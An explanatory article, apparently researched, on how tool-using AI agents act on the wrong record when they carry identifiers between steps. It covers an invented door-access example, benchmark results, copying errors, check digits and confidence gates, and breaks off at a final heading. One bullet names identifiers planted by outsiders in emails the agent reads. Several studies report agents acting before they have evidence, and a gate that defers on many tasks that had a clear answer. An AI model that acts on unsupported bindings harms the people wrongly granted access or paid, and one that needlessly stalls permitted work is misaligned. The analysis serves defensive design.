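# How AI agents book, pay and grant access with identifiers from earlier steps, and how this goes wrong

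## What does an agent do when it looks up a record and then acts on it?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading what they return. The tools are ordinary software, such as a staff directory, a hotel-booking service, a bank's payment interface or an office's door-control system. For many tasks, the agent first uses one tool to search for a record, such as a person or a payee, and receives an identifier, the string that names that one record in the system. It then passes the identifier to a second tool, which books the room, moves the money or opens the door.

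The second tool acts on whichever record the identifier refers to. If the identifier belongs to the wrong person, the tool still works normally, and that person gets the room, the money or the access. A call to the right tool that acts on the wrong record is a wrong-record action, or a "wrong-entity action" in several papers.

### The agent loop

A language model cannot query a database or unlock a door. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a contract between the model and the developer's program. The developer specifies which tools exist and what their inputs look like, the model determines when to call them and with what, and "the model never runs anything on its own". A task then goes round like this:

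1. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments it takes.
2. The model answers with a tool call: the name of a tool and a set of arguments, written in a structured text format called JSON.
3. The program runs the tool with those arguments.
4. The program adds the result, known as the observation, to the conversation so far and sends all of it back to the model.
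5. The model produces either another tool call, and the program goes back to step 3, or a final answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for OpenAI's models in nearly the same steps.

Between the search and the action, the identifier usually exists for the model only as a few characters in a long text, and the model has to write those characters out again in its next call. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting language models to tools. Its specification, *Tools* (2026), gives the example of a shop whose first tool creates a basket and returns its ID. The model "is responsible for carrying `basket_id` forward", and the protocol treats the ID as an ordinary string.

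The Model Context Protocol's designers chose to have the model carry identifiers between steps. Until July 2026, the protocol had sessions, which let a server remember earlier requests. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced their removal and recommended that a tool give the model an explicit identifier and take it back as an argument. The maintainers had found that this worked better than hidden session state, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from tool to tool. They count close to half a billion downloads a month across the main software kits, so a great many agents now carry identifiers themselves.

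OpenAI advises developers to leave the order number out of the refund tool's arguments when the program already has it, and to let ordinary code supply it, so that the model can't miscopy it. But this only helps once the program has identified the record the user wants, and a search that returns two matches doesn't identify it.

### An invented example: access for Maria Silva

The following case is invented. A company's facilities agent receives this request: give Maria Silva access to the Lisbon office tomorrow from 9:00 to 17:00. The agent calls `search_people("Maria Silva")`, and the staff directory returns two records:

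```json
[
  { "person_id": "P-1047", "name": "Maria Silva", "status": "current employee" },
  { "person_id": "P-1074", "name": "Maria Silva", "status": "former contractor" }
]
```

The user means the employee, P-1047. The agent now has to make a binding, that is, a link between the words "Maria Silva" and one of the two identifiers. Depending on its choice, the door system receives either this call:

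```json
{ "name": "grant_access",
  "arguments": { "person_id": "P-1047", "site": "Lisbon",
                 "from": "2026-10-08T09:00", "to": "2026-10-08T17:00" } }
```

or this one:

```json
{ "name": "grant_access",
  "arguments": { "person_id": "P-1074", "site": "Lisbon",
                 "from": "2026-10-08T09:00", "to": "2026-10-08T17:00" } }
```

The two calls differ in the order of two digits. The status field points to the employee, but less firmly than it may seem, because a one-day pass would suit a returning contractor about as well as an employee visiting from another office.

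The format check compares the call with the tool's schema. If the schema requires a person ID made of "P-" and four digits, both IDs pass, however strictly the developer enforces it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains one strict method, constrained decoding. A model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, and at every step the software sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero. On OpenAI's own tests with complicated schemas, a new model with this feature matched the schema every time, while an older model without it scored under 40%. The same announcement warns that the model "may still make mistakes within the values", and OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, has a shorter version of the warning. After "P-10", the schema allows both a 4 and a 7, and even a schema limited to the two IDs from the search would accept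 either one.

The permission check also lets both calls pass. The account behind the request belongs to the facilities agent, whose job is to grant access to the Lisbon office, and both Marias are people it may grant access to. Model Context Protocol advises servers to check on every call whether the caller may use the identifier it has sent, since an identifier is "a name, not a capability". That keeps an agent away from records outside its remit, and P-1074 is inside it. (A door system could have a rule against former contractors. The invented one has none, because contractors do come back for a day's work.)

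The log entry lists the agent's account, the tool, the arguments, the time and the word "success", whether the agent gave access to the right Maria or the wrong one. An auditor could spot the mistake only by going back to the user's request and finding out which Maria the user meant. The agent's closing message, "Maria Silva has access to the Lisbon office tomorrow from 9:00 to 17:00", doesn't reveal the mistake either, because it is true in both cases.

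Agents recover from many mistakes by reading error messages. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. It recommends passing tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. The call with P-1074 produces neither kind of error, so the agent reads a success message and continues.

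### Right or wrong tool, right or wrong record

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) separates whether an agent chose the correct tool from whether it applied the tool to the correct record. Tests of agents often merge these two questions. If we add an invented `revoke_access` tool to the Maria Silva example as the wrong tool, there are four possible outcomes.

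| Tool | Record | What the agent does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | grants access to P-1047 | the task succeeds |
| right | wrong | grants access to P-1074 | wrong-record action |
| wrong | right | revokes access for P-1047 | wrong tool |
| wrong | wrong | revokes access for P-1074 | both wrong |

In their notation, an action *a* consists of a tool *t*, a set of bindings and whatever other arguments the tool needs, such as times. If *t*\* is the correct tool, *e*\* the record the user intended and *ê* the record the agent selected, then

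EntityBindingFailure(*a*) = 1 if *t*(*a*) = *t*\* and *ê*(*a*) ≠ *e*\*, and 0 otherwise.

Most requests refer to more than one thing. "Maria Silva" needs a binding, and so does "the Lisbon office" if the company has two buildings there. One wrong binding is enough to make the action wrong. Sometimes no correct binding exists. If the directory had returned two current employees called Maria Silva with nothing to tell them apart, Suresh Babu and Indukuri would count any grant of access as unsafe, even one that happened to go to the right person. The agent would need to ask the user which one they meant.

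It is useful to separate choosing the wrong tool from acting on the wrong record because an agent can choose the right tool and still act on the wrong record. In the tests, no agent chose the wrong tool, but agents without a check on the target acted on the wrong record in about a quarter of runs.

An agent that always takes the first search result would grant access to P-1047 in the top row of the table, and would look competent. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, therefore judge what an agent has established before it acts as well as the final result. Their example is a refund for a duplicate charge. If the agent looks up charge C1 and then refunds charge C2, the refund is unsupported because the evidence is about C1, even if both charges are for $49.99 and C2 really is the duplicate. Likewise, if the refund returns the reference R42 and the agent has to quote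 it in a message to the customer, the R42 in the message must come from that refund.

Their benchmark suggests that agents find it much easier to recognise a sound action than to arrive at one. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, judged 97.7% of ready-made proposed actions correctly. It fully succeeded in 60.3% of the tasks in which it had to gather the evidence itself and then take exactly one action. Across the models in the study, agents often acted before they had the evidence, but once they had it they usually carried out a single action correctly. Not all of the failures, then, were cases of acting on the wrong record.

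### How the identifier goes wrong

An agent can end up submitting P-1074 by several routes.

- The agent chooses wrongly among the matches: it reads both records and picks the contractor.
- The agent settles on P-1047 but miscopies or loses it on the way, and some steps later it submits P-1074.
- The lookup returns a false result, for instance because a fault in the directory labels P-1074 as the current employee, and no error message accompanies it.
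- The result is stale (correct when the directory produced it, but no longer) or misbound (genuine, but from a different task or situation).
- An outsider plants the identifier, for example in an email that the agent reads while it works on the request.

*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) classifies agent failures differently, into ten modes derived from 2,000 test cases and 4,000 records of agents at work, using models that are now old. These include calling a tool when the request is incomplete (emailing "John" when the contacts hold several Johns), using incorrect parameters, choosing badly among the options a tool returns, and trusting tool results without validation. False, stale and planted identifiers would probably all fall under the last of these. That mode describes the agent's behaviour fairly, but it groups faults that need different remedies. Repeating the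 search fixes a stale record, but it returns the same false answer if the directory itself is faulty. Asking the user which Maria they mean settles the choice between two matches, but it doesn't help if the agent garbles the ID afterwards.

An action can also go wrong when the identifier is correct. For example, the connection may drop after the agent sends `grant_access` for P-1047 but before a reply arrives, so the agent can't tell whether the door system carried out the request. Sending the call again is nearly harmless here, since a second grant for the same person and hours changes little. If the call was a payment, retrying may pay the bill twice, and giving up may leave it unpaid.

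### What a mistake costs, and how much of it people can reverse

Suresh Babu and Indukuri grade the harm of acting on the wrong record by the type of action. Reading the record is low risk; drafting something against it is medium; sending, sharing or updating is high; and deleting, cancelling or closing is critical. They built the scale for office work such as email, calendars and customer records, and they warn that payments and security administration may have different risk profiles. For example, the scale would rate sending money to a stranger as less harmful than cancelling the wrong meeting. For bookings, payments and door access, how long the action takes to have its effect and whether somebody outside the organisation has to agree to reverse it seem to matter more than the type of action. What follows is inferred from how such systems ordinarily work, and contracts and local law change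 the details.

Booking mistakes are usually the easiest to undo. If someone notices a reservation for the wrong guest, or a second one for the right guest, before the free-cancellation period ends, it can be cancelled, perhaps for a fee. After that, the price of the room or seat may be lost. Cancelling the wrong reservation is worse than making one, because the supplier may sell the place to someone else within minutes, and then it can't be recovered even by paying more.

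An instant transfer reaches the other account in seconds, which leaves very little time to catch a mistake. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the stranger who received it may refuse or may have already spent it, and the sender may then have to go to court. Card payments are easier to contest because card schemes run a dispute process. Paying the correct payee twice also does less harm than paying the wrong one once. The correct payee is known, probably wants to keep the customer, and can return the surplus or credit it to the next invoice. If the money went to a stranger, the original bill is still unpaid.

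A door permission is the easiest of the three to withdraw, but its effects are the hardest to undo once someone has used it. If a colleague notices the grant to P-1074 the evening before, one call removes it before any harm is done. Even if nobody notices, there may be no harm, because the former contractor may have handed in her badge or may not know that it works again. But if she walks in at 9:00, withdrawing the permission at 10:00 only keeps her from coming back and doesn't undo whatever she saw, copied or took in that hour. Meanwhile, the employee is locked out, and her call to reception may be the first sign that anything went wrong.

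## How often does an agent choose the wrong record among several matches?

In tests by Suresh Babu and Indukuri, agents that had to proceed without asking the user acted on the wrong record in 24% to 26% of runs. Thirteen of the 60 tasks caused most of these errors, so the rate elsewhere will depend on what people ask for. A check before the action eliminated these errors but also cut the share of completed tasks from 74% to under 32%.

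### Sixty tasks and six methods

Each task gave the agent a request, some tools and a simulated office system. The system held records of people, email threads, documents, calendar events, customer accounts and support tickets, with details such as an owner, a date or a version number. Most tasks also included records that resembled the one the user meant. In a few tasks, it was impossible to tell which record the user meant.

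Suresh Babu and Indukuri ran every task on five models (two from Amazon's Nova family, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) with six methods. That makes 1,800 runs, or 300 for each method. Four of the methods required the agent to act:

- **Direct:** the agent reads the request, the tools and the contents of the system, and makes a call.
- **Semantic filter:** a program first removes the tools that have little to do with the request.
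- **Causal filter:** a program shows the agent only the tools it needs for the next step.
- **Candidate retrieval:** a program looks up the records that might match and lists them for the agent.

The other two let the agent defer by asking a question or declining to act. With the confidence gate, the agent acts only if one record fits clearly better than the others. In the stricter version, the agent must also write down its evidence for the choice.

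| Method | Acted on the right record | Acted on the wrong record | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic filter | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Causal filter | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| Candidate retrieval | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with written evidence | 26.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% |

No agent chose the wrong tool, so the table has no column for that error. This is probably because Suresh Babu and Indukuri designed the tasks to isolate the choice of record. In *Agent Seer* (2026), where some tools closely resemble one another, the choice of tool was correct in only 77% of records. Arguments were a bigger problem there too, with only 42% of records fully correct.

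### Two kinds of request caused most of the errors

The error rate varied widely with the kind of request. The rates below cover the four methods that had to act. The number of tasks in each row was calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of request | Tasks | Wrong-record rate |
|---|---|---|
| The right record depends on a date, or on which of several events the user means | 8 | 90–100% |
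| No unique right record exists | 5 | 92–100% |
| People or objects share a name, or one name appears in several systems | 13 | 20% |
| One clear match, several document versions, similar customer accounts, or near-duplicate records | 34 | 0% |

The direct agent made 78 errors, and 65 of them came from the 13 tasks in the top two rows.

In the tasks about dates and events, the agents typically called the correct rescheduling tool but moved an internal meeting about a product launch instead of the launch event the user meant. Five models from three companies made this kind of mistake in nearly every run. They may share a weakness in interpreting references to time. But when almost every model disagrees with the answer key, the key may also be debatable, and Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that other annotators might disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on.

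The error rate on the five tasks with no unique answer is a poor measure of the models, because any action on these tasks counts as an error and a method that forces the agent to act always fails them. Without these tasks, the direct agent was wrong in 53 of 275 runs, or 19%.

Tasks with shared names are the closest match to the case of the two Maria Silvas. Agents made errors such as emailing the wrong Alex, and the failure rate was exactly 20% for all four methods. The test used five models, so one model failing every such task while the other four passed would produce that figure, though other combinations would too. If one model did account for all the failures, the choice of model mattered more for these tasks than the choice of method.

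Surprisingly, similar customer accounts and near-duplicate records caused no errors. Perhaps some field in those records, such as a version number, let any agent that read it identify the right one. A real staff directory or payee list won't always have such a field, and where it does, the field may be out of date.

### Why a list of candidates did not help

Candidate retrieval had the same error rate as the direct method. One likely reason is that the direct agent could already see the system's contents, so the list of candidates added little information. In a company with 50,000 employees, the agent can't read the whole directory and needs a search to find the two Marias, but it still has to choose between them.

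Retrieval also sets no standard for how much better one record must fit before the agent may act on it. An agent that must act will take the record that fits best, even if it fits only slightly better than the next one. The filters don't set a standard either, since they reduce the number of tools but not the number of records that match "Maria". The semantic filter's small advantage comes from six runs out of 300. In three of them the agent deferred even though the method required it to act, and in the other three it found the right record.

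### A gate before the action

The gate sits between the agent's proposed call and the system that would carry it out. It works in five steps:

1. Each tool has a list of the types of record it needs. `grant_access` would need a person and a site. The start and end times are ordinary arguments, which the gate doesn't examine.
2. For each person or thing the user mentioned, the program collects every record that might match. It should search generously here, because the later steps can't choose a record that this one left out.
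3. Each candidate receives a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits what the user said.
4. The gate accepts the best candidate only if its score is above a minimum and far enough ahead of the runner-up.
5. If every required record passes, the call goes through. Otherwise the agent asks a question that names the candidates and the difference between them, such as whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success.

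If *m* is what the user said, *ê* the best candidate and *e*₂ the runner-up, the rule in step 4 is

*s*(*m*, *ê*) > τ and *s*(*m*, *ê*) − *s*(*m*, *e*₂) > δ,

where *s* is the score, τ the minimum and δ the required lead. The minimum keeps the agent from acting on a record that merely fits less badly than the rest. The lead keeps it from choosing between two records that fit almost equally well.

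Here is the rule applied to the two Marias, with a minimum of 0.80 and a required lead of 0.20. All the numbers are invented.

| What the agent has found | P-1047 (employee) | P-1074 (former contractor) | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request and the two directory records | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.14 | asks |
| The employee's calendar also shows a meeting in Lisbon tomorrow | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | grants access to P-1047 |
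| An old email says a Maria Silva may return to repair the lifts | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 | asks, because 0.75 is below the minimum |
| The search missed the employee, whose record says "M. Silva" | none | 0.84 | no runner-up | grants access to P-1074 |

In the top row, the gate interrupts the user even though the employee was the right choice. A developer could avoid that by lowering the required lead to 0.10, but then the agent would also act on a lead of 0.14 when it points to the wrong person. Changing the required lead can't fix the case in the bottom row, where the agent picks the contractor because the only record that could have outscored hers is missing. A higher minimum might catch this case, but the agent would then ask more questions in all other cases.

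The site has to pass as well. If the company has two buildings in Lisbon, a perfect score for Maria doesn't open either door.

### What the gate cost

The confidence gate completed 95 of its 300 runs and deferred in the other 205. Of these deferrals, 25 were on tasks with no unique answer. This figure is calculated from the difference between two published measures, task success (31.7%) and "safe success" (40.0%), which also gives credit for deferring when nothing can settle the choice. In the other 180 deferrals, 60% of all runs, a right answer existed.

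Suresh Babu and Indukuri report an over-clarification rate of 0%, but they count a question as over-clarification only if the task had a single plausible match to begin with. If two people are called Alex and the available information shows which one the user means, a question about them is unnecessary but isn't counted. The 0% therefore shows that the gate triggered no questions when there was only one plausible match, but not that its other questions were needed.

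Many of the gated agent's deferrals probably didn't prevent an error. The direct agent made no errors in the 170 runs of the 34 tasks in the bottom row of the earlier table. The gated agent completed only 95 runs in all, so it must have deferred in at least 75 of those 170.

The gate exchanged 78 errors for 205 deferrals. If each deferral leads to one question, and the user's answer always leads to the right action, the gate is worth using whenever an error does more harm than asking about 2.6 questions. A transfer to a stranger easily does more harm than that, and so does a door pass for the wrong person if she uses it. A draft email to the wrong Alex may not. But the 2.6 figure comes from a test full of records that are easy to confuse. Most requests in an ordinary office presumably have one clear match, and users who have to answer many needless questions may stop reading them carefully.

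Writing down the evidence made the gate stricter in this test, and the agent completed 17 fewer runs. It didn't make the gate safer, because errors were already at zero. The written evidence might still help an auditor see why the agent chose P-1074.

The zero error rate is uncertain because the gated agent acted only 95 times. Even if those runs were independent, a true error rate of up to about 3% per action would be compatible with seeing no errors. They aren't independent, because the same tasks recur across the models. The test is also small and synthetic, covers single decisions rather than errors that build up over several steps, and includes no payments or door systems. Suresh Babu and Indukuri say that their rates describe the constructed tasks and don't estimate how common such errors are in use.

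The test also didn't try particular values for the minimum and the lead. It used a structured prompt, with no separate scoring program, to tell the model to compare the candidates and act only if one had enough support. A developer who wants to build the numerical version therefore needs a source of good scores. The simplest would be to ask the model how confident it is. *GraphACM* (2026) tested how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will complete a task, in simulated households, everyday apps and a web shop. When a successful task was paired with a failed one, the successful task had the higher confidence in about 77% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. A method that compares the agent's actions over ten attempts at the same task reached 81%. These figures are for whole tasks and may not apply to choosing among records, but they suggest that an agent relying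 on stated confidence would act on some wrong Marias and hold back on some right ones.

### Agents that may ask often guess anyway

The comparison favors the gate over the other methods because only the gated agents could ask. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that different prompts or explicit rules for asking might have made the other methods safer. The comparison lacks an agent that can ask at any time but has no gate requiring it to.

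In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents carry out tasks on websites using what the user's camera sees. In some tasks, the agent must ask the user a question before it can know which item to select. Four models made 112 scored attempts at such tasks and selected the right item in 78. Reviewers then went through those 78 attempts step by step to see what the agent knew when it chose. At least two items were still plausible in 69 of them, and the agent had received an answer that settled the choice in only three. Checking only the final result would not have revealed this. Allowing an agent to ask therefore doesn't ensure that it finds out which item is right before selecting one.

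Asking doesn't guarantee the right choice either. *DSABench* (2026) compared agents that could never ask the user with agents that could ask once and receive a controlled answer, on 105 tasks where the databases needed depend on what the user means. Full success rose from zero to between 36% and 38%, so agents that could ask still failed more than 60% of the tasks. The rise overstates the benefit of asking, partly because the scoring required agents to label these tasks as interactive, and agents that could not ask almost never did.

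A better test of the gate would penalise both wrong guesses and needless questions. CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants that *TRACE* (2026) uses, is built on that principle. The agent should resolve an ambiguity itself where it can and ask the driver only when it must.

### Wrong arguments in airline and retail tests

The best-known tests of agents that handle bookings are τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench. A simulated customer asks for something such as a flight change or a product exchange, and the agent has to use the company's database tools and follow its policy. A program then compares the result with a reference answer. Several studies from 2026 sort the failures by type, but the closest category to acting on the wrong record is "wrong arguments", which also includes wrong dates, reasons and numbers of bags.

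*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) classified the failures of three models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. Wrong arguments made up 33.9% of the failures in the airline tasks and 20.0% in the retail tasks. Given the models' success rates, that is about 10% of all airline runs and 7% of all retail runs. The share that involved the wrong record is probably smaller. But these agents had help that most agents lack: a separate list of the records they had read, and a program that blocked some faulty calls, such as calls on another customer's order.

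Agents more often failed by leaving out a required action, which accounted for 47.7% of the airline failures and 69.9% of the retail failures. Often the agent looked up the right records, ran into a complication over payment and handed the customer to a human. *MANTRA* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written procedures, found that failing to make a required call was the largest category of failure for every model. The skipped calls were mostly lookups, such as fetching the details of an order or the status of a flight, and an agent that skips a lookup won't find out that several records match.

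Some newer models fail few tasks, which limits how often they can make any kind of error. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, GLM-5.2 completed 89.3% of the airline tasks and 81.6% of the retail tasks, so its wrong-argument rates can't be higher than about 11% and 18%. Kimi K3 completed only 70.0% and 49.1%. Some correct answers are also recorded as failures. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but was marked wrong because the reference answer of $1,628 included reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

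By contrast, *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports that an agent's arguments were 99.67% accurate, according to a model that judged the conversations. The simulated users followed fixed workflows and probably supplied the values the agent needed. These rates would all make sense if agents rarely mishandle clear requests but often mishandle unclear ones, though no single study has tested this across all these settings.

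Some wrong targets break a written rule, and ordinary code can catch those. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports on a program that checked each call against the company's policy. In 1,368 retail trials it blocked 153 calls, 24 of them over where a refund should go. Agents still succeeded in 108 of the 131 trials with a blocked call. Such a rule works only when the right target can be specified in advance, for example when a refund must go back to the original card, so it can't determine which of two eligible products a customer wants.

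In 483 conversations from *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026), real people played the customers and GPT-5.2 was the agent. The agent completed 61% of the tasks, or 75% when failures caused by the customers or the test software are excluded. The agent was therefore at fault in roughly one conversation in five. Acting on the wrong item, order or reservation was one of several kinds of agent failure.

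In one of their cases, the customer helped cause the error. The customer was supposed to exchange wireless earbuds with the wrong water resistance for the cheapest suitable pair from the same order, which cost $232.49. The person playing the customer forgot to mention the order and asked for "the cheapest option". The agent proposed a $226.49 pair from the shop's catalogue, and the customer accepted. A gate would probably have allowed the exchange, because the request as typed had one clear answer. In another run of the same task, the agent listed three pairs, including the right one, and asked the customer to choose. The customer picked the $226.49 pair again.

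In a different task, a customer wanted to swap white earbuds for blue ones at the same price or less. Several blue pairs qualified, but the agent presented one of them as the available option, and the customer confirmed it without seeing the others. The agent then changed the order to that pair, which was the wrong one.

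## Does an identifier stay correct as the agent carries it through later steps?

An agent that has found the right record can still act on a different one a few steps later. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested eight models on multi-step office tasks. In 18% of the workflows that began with the right record, the agent later acted on a wrong one. The agent seems to miscopy characters less often than it writes a valid identifier that belongs to another record, at least when it copies one identifier at a time.

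### How a model copies an identifier

When a model repeats an identifier such as "P-1047", it predicts the likely tokens one at a time instead of copying and pasting the text. This process doesn't guarantee that the result matches the original.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested copying in several leading models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models had to reproduce long strings of only two symbols and convert lists of 200 to 500 measurements into program code. All failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and on longer inputs they often got well under half exactly right.

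A model can copy a string in two ways. It can go by position, writing the twelfth character of the original as the twelfth character of the copy, or by context, finding where the last few characters it wrote appeared earlier and writing whatever followed them there. Wen and colleagues think that models combine the two. Copying by context fails when the same few characters appear in several places, and they deliberately used strings with many repeats. When they built strings by repeating a short block and then changing some symbols at random, accuracy fell as more of the repeats stayed intact.

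*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast with strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. Leading models copied random letters almost flawlessly but often failed on long runs of a single letter. Given 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many in one case, stopped early in another and returned nothing in a third.

A UUID (universally unique identifier, usually 32 random-looking digits and letters) is like the random strings, so a current model should nearly always copy one correctly. An account number with a long row of zeros is more like the difficult strings, though it is much shorter than most of them.

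If models copy by context, they may be more likely to confuse two similar identifiers in the same search result than to miscopy one long identifier on its own, though neither study tested this. In the Maria Silva example, the directory's answer contains both P-1047 and P-1074. Once the model has written "P-10", those characters match two places in that answer, one followed by 47 and the other by 74.

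### Copying many identifiers at once

Even a very low error rate matters if the agent copies enough identifiers. If it copies each of *N* items correctly with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is

*q*^*N*.

If *q* is 99.9%, an agent that copies three identifiers gets them all right 99.7% of the time. It gets every account number right in 90.5% of payment runs with 100 account numbers, and in 60.6% of runs with 500.

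Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, treat this formula as an optimistic estimate. They gave 11 open-weight models (which anyone can download) lists of 100, 300 or 500 long decimal numbers and asked for code containing every number exactly. The models succeeded in 909 of 2,200 runs with 100 numbers and in none of the 4,400 runs with longer lists.

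A constant error rate can't explain that drop. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, made no mistakes in its 100-number runs, which covered about 20,000 numbers in total. If each copy were an independent attempt, *q* would have to be about 99.985% or higher, and the model should have copied at least 95% of the 300-number lists perfectly, but it copied none of them perfectly. Haque and colleagues believe that copying gets less reliable as the list grows, but they can't rule out that an output limit cut some answers short.

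The test therefore provides little evidence about a single person ID, but it is a good reason not to let an agent write out 300 payees in one call. Haque and colleagues recommend leaving the planning to the model and the copying to ordinary software. For a payment run, the agent would give the payment tool the name of the payee file, and the tool would read the account numbers from it.

### Valid values that don't fit the task

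Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted the faulty arguments in tool calls into five classes:

- **Missing information:** the agent leaves out a value that the task needs.
- **Redundant information:** it adds a restriction that the user didn't ask for.
- **Hallucinated name:** it invents an argument that the tool doesn't have.
- **Specification mismatch:** the value has the wrong type or format, or lies outside the permitted range.
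- **Task deviation:** the tool accepts the value, but it doesn't fit what the user asked for. The wrong region, time or ID belongs here.

Wrong-record actions are a form of task deviation. Xiong and colleagues also tested where the faulty arguments come from, using four older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They repeated 600 runs per model with 15 different alterations to the request, the tool's documentation or the tool's results. Deleting one detail from the user's request caused task deviation in 42% to 59% of runs, because the models made up a value to fill the gap. When the researchers instead added the prefix "ID_" to identifiers in the tool's results, task deviation occurred in 1% to 20% of runs, about as often as when they changed only the style of the field names. Current models would presumably do better, but the comparison suggests that gaps in the request did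 more harm than unfamiliar-looking identifiers.

### What check digits catch

Some identifiers have built-in protection against copying errors. An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, has two check digits right after the country code. Banking software tests the whole number as follows:

1. Move the first four characters to the end.
2. Replace each letter with a number: A becomes 10, B becomes 11, and so on up to Z, which becomes 35.
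3. Divide the resulting number by 97.
4. Accept the IBAN only if the remainder is 1.

DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00 is a German sample number that appears in many guides to the format. The first two steps turn it into 370400440532013000131489, which leaves a remainder of 1. If an agent writes "0523" instead of "0532", the remainder is 36 and the software rejects the number.

The test catches every error of this sort. Changing one digit changes the large number by *d* × 10^*k*, where *d* is between 1 and 9. Swapping two different neighbouring digits changes it by 9*d* × 10^*k*. 97 is prime and divides neither amount, so the remainder always changes. A number with several wrong digits has roughly a 1 in 97 chance of passing.

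A company could protect its staff IDs in the same way by adding two check digits to the end, chosen so that the full number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. P-1047 becomes P-104761, and P-1074 becomes P-107477. If the agent swaps the 4 and the 7 in the employee's ID, it submits P-107461, which leaves a remainder of 82, and the door system returns an error instead of letting the contractor in.

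But if the agent submits P-107477, the call passes, because that is the contractor's ID exactly as the directory printed it. Likewise, an IBAN check rejects a mistyped account number but accepts a different supplier's account.

### Short handles instead of long identifiers

A developer can also design the program so that the model never copies the real identifier. The program keeps P-1047 and P-1074 in a table and shows the model a handle for each, such as `maria-employee` and `maria-contractor`. The model calls `grant_access` with `maria-employee`, and the program replaces the handle with P-1047 before it contacts the door system. If the model writes a handle that isn't in the table, the program returns an error and the model can try again.

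Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with numbers counted from zero. The company found that this made Claude significantly more precise in retrieval tasks, though it gives no figures. Bhayani (2026), in *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors*, argues for plain whole numbers because a model filling in a UUID may produce one that looks real but doesn't exist in the system. Since leading models copy random strings so well, this seems most likely when the real UUID is no longer in the model's context.

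Agents may make fewer errors with short IDs, but a larger share of those errors will go unnoticed. A made-up UUID almost never belongs to anyone, so the system reports that it can't find the record. But if a company has assigned 5,000 of the 10,000 IDs from P-0000 to P-9999, a randomly altered ID belongs to a real person about half the time.

Descriptive handles reduce this risk, because an agent is less likely to write `maria-contractor` by accident than to write 2 instead of 1. The program also shouldn't reuse a handle within a task. If 1 means the employee after one search and somebody else after the next, an agent that reuses the earlier 1 will act on the wrong record.

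### When the agent switches to another record

Check digits and handles don't help if the agent loses track of which record "it" refers to. Suresh Babu and Indukuri distinguish two ways a multi-step task can go wrong. In drift, the agent starts with the right record but later acts on another one. In propagation, the agent starts with the wrong record and keeps using it in later steps.

Let *ê*ₖ be the record the agent uses in its *k*th action and *e*\*ₖ the right one. Then

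Drift = 1 if *ê*₁ = *e*\*₁ and *ê*ₖ ≠ *e*\*ₖ for some later *k*, and 0 otherwise.

Propagation = 1 if *ê*₁ ≠ *e*\*₁ and *ê*ₖ ≠ *e*\*ₖ for some later *k*, and 0 otherwise.

No workflow can count as both, so if a remedy reduces drift but increases propagation, the results will show it.

The test used 200 invented workflows of three to eight steps, involving calendars, customer accounts, documents and support tickets. The eight models came from Amazon, Meta and Anthropic and ranged from the small Nova Micro to Claude Opus 4.5. In one workflow, the calendar contains four events named "Weekly Sync". The user first asks for the customer-facing one and later says "Reschedule that meeting to 4pm" and "Then cancel it". The words "customer-facing" don't appear again, so the agent has to remember which meeting the user means.

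Besides the 18% drift rate, Suresh Babu and Indukuri report how often agents chose the wrong record at each action. The rate was about 8% for the first two actions and 28% for the third. Only 128 runs had a third action, compared with 288 for the first two, but the difference in workflows doesn't explain the rise, because the rate in those 128 runs alone went from 3% to 28%. Those runs may cover as few as 16 different workflows, though, since the study tested eight models.

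The agents had the information they needed to avoid drifting, because each prompt included the earlier instructions, the identifiers the agent had already used, and a direction not to switch silently to a different record. The measure can't distinguish an agent that forgot the earlier record from one that reinterpreted "it" as a different record. The third action may also have been harder in itself. In one published workflow, that action is an email to the owner of a customer account, so the agent has to get from the account to a person.

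Suresh Babu and Indukuri say that these rates don't estimate how often agents drift in actual use. Real office workflows may have 15 to 50 steps, messier records and other people changing the data at the same time.

### Locking the first identifier

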